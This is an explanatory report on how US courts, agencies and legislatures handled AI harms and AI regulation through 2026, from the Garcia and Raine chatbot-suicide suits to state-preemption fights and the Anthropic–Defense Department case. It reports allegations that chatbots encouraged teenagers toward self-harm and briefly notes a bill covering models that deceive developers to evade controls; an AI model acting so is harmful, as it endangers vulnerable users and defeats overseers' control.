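In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. Setzer had talked for months with one based on *Game of Thrones* before he died by suicide in February 2024. Her lawsuit was the first widely reported one to blame a chatbot for a child's death.

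### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Garcia also sued Character Technologies' founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared talking with an AI character to talking with a computer-controlled video game character. The Supreme Court has treated video games as protected speech since 2011, and parents who blamed a song or a film for a suicide have nearly always lost because those works are protected too.

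On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress but let most of the others proceed, including those against Google. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, Legal Newsline reported. According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the argument again. Some commentators wrongly took this as a ruling that chatbots have no free-speech protection. She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots write.

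Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called it unfortunate, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's analysis cursory. Their strongest argument is that the First Amendment protects readers as well as writers. If a state could punish a company for a chatbot's answer about an election, it could control what voters learn, whether or not anyone counts as the author.

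Garcia's side could answer that something can communicate and still be a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to readers who ate a poisonous species, because product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, and a chart maker can be liable if a pilot crashes while following a faulty one. A chatbot that discusses poetry resembles the book, while one that a company designed to keep a lonely teenager talking doesn't fit either comparison well.

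No appeals court decided the point, so Conway's ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE offered the judge a brief supporting an early appeal, but in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, without disclosing the terms.

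### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. Adam had started using ChatGPT as a study aid, and his parents claim that it later encouraged him to harm himself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict liability for a defective product.

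The parents allege that OpenAI could block conversations automatically, and did so when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to when users talked about self-harm. If the documents support this, a jury could find the company careless without understanding much about language models. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than a hundred times.

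MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge agreed in February to group 12 similar suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The suits include claims by adults. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still described the families as learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

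Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight mainly accuse the company of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent. The advertising accusation avoids much of the free-speech problem. The First Amendment does not protect false claims made to sell a product, so a state suing over them does not have to show that the chatbot's words were unprotected.

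### The social media trials

No comparable chatbot case had reached a verdict by then, so the nearest guide to what juries might do was the 2026 litigation over social media. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since early childhood. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before.

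The companies then asked the Los Angeles judge to overturn the verdict, citing the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Daily Journal's *Judge upholds $6M social media addiction verdict against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reported that the judge refused in June, reasoning that the claims concerned the design of the apps. Meta appealed in July.

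The first federal test case brought by a school district ended before a jury heard it. Breathitt County, in rural Kentucky, had sued four companies for more than $60 million. The companies settled in May on terms they did not disclose, and the deals covered only that district's case, one of about 1,200 similar ones, Fortune (2026) reported.

The states got much more. Four of them took Meta to trial in Oakland on August 18, and eight days later Meta settled with nearly every state. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on rivals accepting similar duties. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and within a year Meta must be able to reliably tell children, teenagers and adults apart.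 The judge signed the agreement as a consent judgment, so a court can enforce it. Most of the terms last ten years, according to Meta.

These cases are an imperfect guide to a chatbot trial. Section 230 probably helps AI companies less than it helps Meta, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model rather than from another user. The First Amendment may help AI companies more, because the Raines have to rely largely on what ChatGPT wrote, while the Los Angeles plaintiff could blame notifications and endless feeds. Jurors in a suicide case would also have to decide whether the chatbot caused the death of someone who may have been unwell before using it.

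### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. The company attributed the filing first to its costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026)), though many headlines blamed the lawsuits.

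Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that Character.AI had debts of more than $50 million. In early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Unless Character.AI has substantial other assets, some of its creditors will not be repaid in full.

For families with claims, the filing changes several things:

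- **Their lawsuits against the company stop.** A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most suits against the debtor. A family has to file a claim in the bankruptcy case by a deadline, and one that learns of the harm later may miss it.
- **They join a line.** Lenders with collateral and the lawyers running the bankruptcy get paid first. An injured family usually ranks alongside ordinary suppliers.
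- **The buyer may owe them nothing.** Bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a company's assets free of old claims, although claimants can object.
- **They can still pursue others.** The halt normally covers only the bankrupt company. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the maker of OxyContin, that a Chapter 11 plan cannot cancel claims against third parties without the claimants' consent. Google therefore remains a possible defendant for families that have not settled with it.

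A court victory is worth less against a company that cannot pay, and in Shavell's model this is the main weakness of liability. Garcia's family was fortunate to sue early and to have Google as a second defendant. A family whose child was harmed on the same app in 2026 may have a stronger case, because the company had more warning by then, but still recover less.

States have more freedom to act because the automatic halt does not stop governments from enforcing safety laws, though they must collect any money through the bankruptcy process like other creditors. Two days after the filing, a group of attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that this was a reservation of rights, not an objection. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. The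 company now says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, how they limit children's use and how they make money from users' attention.

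The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel information for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. The orders required the companies to answer but not to change any product. Melissa Holyoak, then a Republican commissioner, said in a statement that she had pressed for the study after reports that companies' own employees had warned them about young users.

Studies of this kind are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. The law bars it from publishing trade secrets, so the 2024 report covered the industry's general practices and gave much less detail about any one company. The staff also recommended that Congress pass a privacy law, which showed the limits of what the agency could do on its own.

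The FTC can sue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, and it enforces the federal law on collecting data from children under 13. But no statute clearly empowers it to set safety rules for what a chatbot may discuss with a 15-year-old. If the agency tried to set them under its general powers, it would face a long procedure and probably a lawsuit over its authority.

### Companion-chatbot statutes

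Garcia told a Senate subcommittee about her son on September 16, 2025, five days after the FTC's orders. Garcia (2025) attached papers from her lawsuit as exhibits and cited interviews in which one of the company's founders discussed the product with investors. By then New York had passed a law, effective November 5, 2025, that requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person.

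California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a broader law, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations, but not customer-service bots. Operators must:

- tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- follow and publish a procedure for handling talk of suicide;
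- remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit images away from those minors.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcing the law does not depend on one official.

The weak point is the word "know", because an operator that doesn't check ages may not know that a 14-year-old is using its app. Some child-safety groups withdrew their support after late amendments narrowed the bill. They preferred another bill, which would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar dangers. Newsom vetoed that bill, saying it could end up banning minors from such tools altogether.

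A shorter California law from the same session may matter more in court. It bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A family suing a chatbot company must still prove negligence or a defect.

Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026. In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A separate bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability law, and so resolve the issue that divided the two sides in *Garcia*.

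### The three venues side by side

The table counts time from October 2024, when Garcia filed her suit.

| Venue | First binding result | Who is bound | Who could take part | Facts made public | Still undecided | How it could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | *Garcia* settlement, January 2026 (over 14 months) | The families and companies that signed | The parties; outsiders could only offer briefs | The families' allegations and extracts from chats, but few internal company documents | Whether chatbot output is protected speech, and whether a chatbot is a product | The contract is hard to undo, but the ruling binds no other judge |
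| Agency | FTC orders, September 2025 (almost 11 months) | Seven companies, which must answer questions | FTC staff and the seven companies | The companies' names and the topics of the questions | Whether any of the seven broke federal law | The FTC can drop the study |
| Legislatures | New York's law, November 2025 (over 12 months), then California's, January 2026 (over 14 months) | Operators of companion chatbots used in each state | Anyone who could persuade a legislator or testify | Testimony, and from July 2027 California's yearly counts of referrals to crisis services | Whether minors should use companion chatbots at all | Repeal, amendment, a federal law that displaces it, or a ruling that it violates free speech |

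The dates are surprisingly close. New York had a law in force before the first court case ended, despite legislatures' reputation for slowness. The FTC acted first but required the least. The court row makes the courts look better than they should, because the settlement is binding only as a contract. The Meta case is a better measure of how long it takes to get a judgment on how a company must treat young users. The states that filed it in October 2023 waited almost three years.

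How each result could end depends partly on the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws but leave child-safety laws alone. California's statute is therefore safer from preemption than most state AI laws, as long as Congress and the White House keep that exception. A free-speech challenge is the bigger threat, because if an appeals court ruled that chatbot output is speech, companies could cite the ruling against both the statutes and the lawsuits.

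### What each venue supplied

Only a court could compensate Garcia, because her son died before any state had a law on companion chatbots, and new statutes usually apply only to later conduct. Judges could apply the much older law of negligence and defective products to the app.

Courts also have the best record of revealing what companies knew. Meta's internal documents were central to Tennessee's case, according to Hall's *Internal Meta documents were at the center* (2026). In the same trial, a Meta safety executive told jurors she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram, though she thought the evidence so far showed only "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). The chatbot cases have revealed less, because *Garcia* settled before trial and the California cases are at an early stage.

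The Meta judgment shows that litigation can also produce detailed rules. It includes daily limits, age checks and an outside auditor, terms one would expect in a regulation. But lawyers for Meta and the states chose the numbers without publishing a draft for comment. The auditor's reports will probably stay confidential, as Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix, so parents may never learn whether the measures work. An agency making the same rules would have had to publish its evidence and answer criticism. But it could hardly have obtained $12 billion, and its rules might still be in draft.

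The FTC asked seven companies the same questions at once, including some companies that no family had sued. This lets the agency compare Character.AI with Snap and Google and judge whether it was unusually careless, which a lawsuit against one company doesn't allow. So far this advantage is mainly potential, because the comparison helps only the FTC's staff until the agency publishes it or acts on it.

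Legislators could impose a duty on every operator before another child was harmed, and decide how cautious to be. Newsom made that choice when he vetoed the stricter bill, and voters who disagree know he was responsible. The Los Angeles jurors were unelected, and they decided one woman's case.

Companies changed their practices before any of the three venues had finished, and the law is still far from final. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In October, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. By then it was facing several lawsuits, the FTC's questions and a new Senate bill, so it is impossible to say which of them mattered most.

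### Weaknesses of the comparison

This is only one issue, and it is unusual because hardly anyone defends chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. The eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 were seven Republicans and a Democrat. Hawley is a conservative Republican, and Blumenthal and Durbin are Democrats. When the public mostly agrees, comparing the venues is little help in judging whether people would accept a loss more readily from a court than from a legislature. The clearest losers so far are companies, which comply with or appeal decisions for reasons that have little to do with perceived legitimacy.

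Polls don't show whether parents would rather have a jury, the FTC or their state legislature decide what a chatbot may say to a 14-year-old. The best-known surveys of teenagers and chatbots measure use. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, found in 2025 that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. The polls that found large majorities wanting more regulation asked about AI in general.

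The venues also influenced one another. Garcia's court papers went to the Senate. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, attributes the Meta settlement partly to the evidence at trial and partly to a bill pending in California. Legislators might have moved more slowly without the lawsuits, and defendants might have settled for less without the threat of legislation. The table lists results under each venue that the others helped to produce.

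Measuring from Garcia's complaint also favors the courts. Her lawsuit is what made the danger widely known, so the courts already had a case when the FTC and legislators still had to notice the issue and respond. Counting from her son's death in February 2024 would add eight months to every row without changing the order.

The table is least fair to agencies, because its agency row mostly reflects powers Congress had not given the FTC. The FTC could demand information from companies and enforce a general law against deceptive business practices. The Food and Drug Administration can require evidence of safety before a company sells a medical device, and in November 2025 its advisers met to discuss chatbots that treat mental illness. But a company can usually avoid that requirement by not claiming to treat anything, and Character.AI marketed itself as entertainment.

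## Who chooses the venue

Megan Garcia sued because only a court could award her damages. But companies, trade associations and governments usually have several places to take a question, and tend to pick the one where they expect to win. Political scientists call this venue shopping. As a result, a question about AI may reach a court, an agency or a legislature for reasons unrelated to which of them would decide it best.

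Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones popularized this idea in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), arguing that the institution in charge of an issue can change, often after people start to see the issue differently. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress controlled American nuclear power, and press coverage was mostly about cheap energy and progress. Opponents could not win there, so they went to other congressional committees, licensing hearings, state governments and the courts. Their campaigns drew attention to accidents and waste. Once people saw nuclear power as a safety problem, more officials had a reason to claim a say in it. By the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, though rising costs were also a major reason.

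The losing side has the most to gain from a change of venue. Food companies that could not stop Vermont from requiring labels on genetically modified food persuaded Congress to override the law. Sarah Pralle, who studied campaigns over Canadian forests, argued in 2003 that the choice is often less calculated. Groups also go where they have experience and contacts, so an organization with ten lawyers on its staff will probably sue.

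### The fight over state AI laws

The biggest American dispute over venue in AI is whether state legislatures may act at all. A federal law can preempt state laws as a ceiling, which forbids states to require more than it does, or as a floor, which lets them require more. Suppose Congress required employers to tell applicants that software had scored them. A state could also make employers explain the score if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

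Much of the technology industry wants federal law to set a ceiling on state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the argument of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumptions. The count of state laws is better evidence of a patchwork of differing rules, though only about one bill in nine passed.

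Supporters of preemption have tried one venue after another. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1. By November, Republicans were again looking for a bill that could carry preemption, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They tried the defense bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to oppose, but that attempt also failed, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

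President Trump then acted without Congress. A president cannot displace state law by executive order, so the order he signed on December 11, 2025, put pressure on the states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband program. The attorney general repeated the complaint that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in the memo that created the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026).

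The task force faces a difficult precedent. The executive order told it to argue, among other things, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument against a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado AI Act, the only state law that the executive order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado's legislators replaced the law the next month, so the suit probably mattered more for the pressure it put on them than for any precedent it will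 set.

Meanwhile Congress had taken up the question again. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By September Senate negotiators had a more ambitious draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state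 AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a new outline of her bill that changes the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, so state laws that protect people more would survive. She has not released the full text. If Congress passed the bill, companies could have to follow both the federal law and a patchwork of state laws.

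Few people in this dispute consistently prefer one venue. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill before a Connecticut legislative committee, then asked the governor to veto it, and lost both times. It wants Congress to overrule the states. It has much less reason to want a new copyright statute, because it argues in court that existing law already protects AI training. Republicans who usually defend states' rights have led the push for preemption, though nearly all of them voted to remove the moratorium in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, has tried to influence who sits in Congress. It planned to spend millions on advertising against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for the House.

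Each side can cite polls. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about as many voters wanted state governments to oversee AI as wanted Congress to. Around the same time, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that campaigned against preemption, paid for a YouGov poll in which voters opposed blocking state AI laws by about three to one. These results are compatible, because people who want AI regulated have good reason to protect state laws while Congress has not done so, even if they would prefer a federal law. If a trade group asked whether companies should follow one national standard or fifty different ones, most people would probably choose the national standard, including many who opposed preemption in the YouGov poll.

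### Four answers to who should decide

People who want Congress to decide can point out that developers train one model for the whole country, and that only Congress can bind all of them, pay for enforcement and give victims everywhere a right to sue. Its members also answer to voters. But Congress may have to give up something more valuable to pass a good law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced models, but calls it "net-negative" as written because it would preempt so many state laws. If the federal law proved too weak, states could not fill the gap, and Congress might take decades to revisit the issue.

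Supporters of a new expert agency point to how quickly AI changes. Specialists can update a list of dangerous abilities every year and require tests before a model's release. Scherer's proposed certification agency is one example. But since the Supreme Court's removal-power decision, a president can usually fire such an agency's leaders at will, so the power to block dangerous models could be used to block models from companies that have annoyed the president. The powers that would make the agency useful also increase this risk, and a licensing agency would have far more power over AI companies than any federal body does now.

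The case for letting states lead is partly that they are the ones acting and partly that one state's mistakes do little harm elsewhere. Colorado replaced its AI Act within about two years without disturbing employers in Ohio. Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic version of this argument in 1932, when he compared a state to a laboratory that can try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. One state's AI laws may affect the others, however. A company that finds it too expensive to build separate products may follow California's rules everywhere, which would let legislators Texans cannot vote for decide what Texans can use. State officials also lack the classified intelligence that federal testers can use to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

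Others think courts applying existing law are enough for now. Laws against negligence, fraud and discrimination already apply to companies that use AI. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let a man pursue an age discrimination case under a 1967 law on behalf of other job applicants over 40. The defendant, Workday, makes software that many employers use to screen applicants. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar argument for relying on existing law in 1996, when he opposed special laws for the internet and compared them to a "law of the horse". He thought lawmakers who barely understood a new technology would do better to improve general rules than to write special ones.

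That works when an existing law forbids the harm. If no law requires an employer to tell applicants about the software, a judge cannot create that duty. Liability also still has the weaknesses in Shavell's model, since some victims never sue and some companies could not pay.

### What fell to judges in the Anthropic case

A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, raised a much harder question for judges than the Workday case did. No federal statute settles whether a company that sells AI to the military may forbid some uses of it. Older laws limit surveillance, but Anthropic thought Congress had not written them with AI in mind.

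The facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying Claude was not reliable enough for such work.

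On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic endangered national security, and the second implied that national security depended on Anthropic. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade defense contractors to do any business with the company.

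The department relied on two procurement statutes that let it exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Congress had required challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, to be filed only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in San Francisco. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

Judge Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo. By then its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining argument was that the department could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the statute.

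On September 25, the Washington court reached the opposite result under the other statute, by two votes to one. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something, with or without bad intent. CCIA, which had filed a brief for Anthropic, dislikes the ruling and quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent at length. Henderson thought Congress had meant hostile actors who use deception, and that under the majority's reading any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department found unreasonable would count as a risk.

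The judges spent months on whether the government had retaliated and what "manipulate" means. Nobody asked them to decide whether AI should choose human targets, and they could not have done so. Lin noted that the department was free to pick another vendor, so even if Anthropic had won completely, the military could have done the same things with another company's model. Hegseth's best argument was that elected leaders, not a software vendor, should decide how the country fights, while Anthropic's was that a company should not have to supply a product for work it considers unsafe. A judge can protect the company from punishment without deciding who is right about the weapons.

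The case also shows how much the venue can matter when the facts are the same. The San Francisco judge examined the government's motives closely, while the Washington majority stressed deference on national security. In April, the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing an active military conflict. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to grant the request, because the court has reversed earlier rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Congress could make much of this litigation unnecessary. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should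 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* recommends writing limits into the 2027 defense bill. The previous year's defense bill was supposed to include preemption.

### Combining the venues

The three venues can divide the work of settling a question. In the most common design, a statute sets the aim, an agency fills in and updates the details, and courts check that the agency stays within its powers. The FRONTIER Act follows this design. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill itself defines a critical safety incident, which includes theft of a model's weights (its learned numbers) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive reports of these incidents, license the outside organizations that check developers' work, and write the detailed rules after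 public comment.

Because the bill gives the official these powers explicitly, a court would have less reason to strike the rules down than if an agency had interpreted an old statute broadly to cover AI. The bill's weak point is its schedule, which allows 180 days for each of three sets of rules, when ordinary rules often take years. Officials in a hurry may put too little evidence and reasoning on record, and judges can reject a rule for that. The bill also does little to keep a president from steering the rules, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary.

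A statute can also give states limited power to regulate. Under the Clean Air Act, California may ask the Environmental Protection Agency for permission to set stricter standards for new cars, and other states may copy California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers face two sets of rules at most. An AI law built this way would address much of the industry's complaint about facing fifty sets of rules and still let states go further than Congress. Politics could still undo parts of the arrangement, as in June 2025, when President Trump signed resolutions canceling several of California's permissions.

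It is hard to tell from legal designs like these whether the public will accept the result. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that lawmakers should aim for acceptance directly, because people may resist a system that works well if they do not think anyone had the right to impose it. His idea of legitimacy is close to perceived legitimacy, and he proposes three principles for building it.

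Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as entitled to make them, so that everyone can see who wrote them. For Abiri, these rules are statutes and agency rules for governments' own use of AI, and codes supervised by a regulator for private companies. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook in one fixed place with a record of every change. Contestation means a person can challenge a decision, get an impartial review by a published deadline, and receive a remedy if the decision was wrong. For the hiring software, a legislature or a labor agency would write the disclosure duty, applicants could look up what the software may consider, and someone outside the company would review a disputed rejection.

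Abiri builds the principles mainly from political and legal theory. The most direct evidence he cites is a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), which found that people in China considered even online censorship more legitimate when the government followed legal forms. Signs of fair treatment, such as giving people a say, had a larger effect. Both findings suggest procedure matters to people, but the study was not about AI, and opinion under an authoritarian government may be a poor guide to how Americans would react.

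Integration also doesn't settle the dispute over preemption, because Americans recognize both Congress and their state legislatures as entitled to make law. It does count somewhat against a new AI agency, which few people would know. Frequent updates undermine familiarity, since people cannot learn categories that an agency keeps changing. Abiri proposes advance notice and a guide that matches old categories to new ones. Contestation is the easiest principle to fake, for example by sending everyone who files a challenge the same form letter. Abiri warns that people learn to see the process as a performance when reviewers depend on the company they review or never change an outcome.
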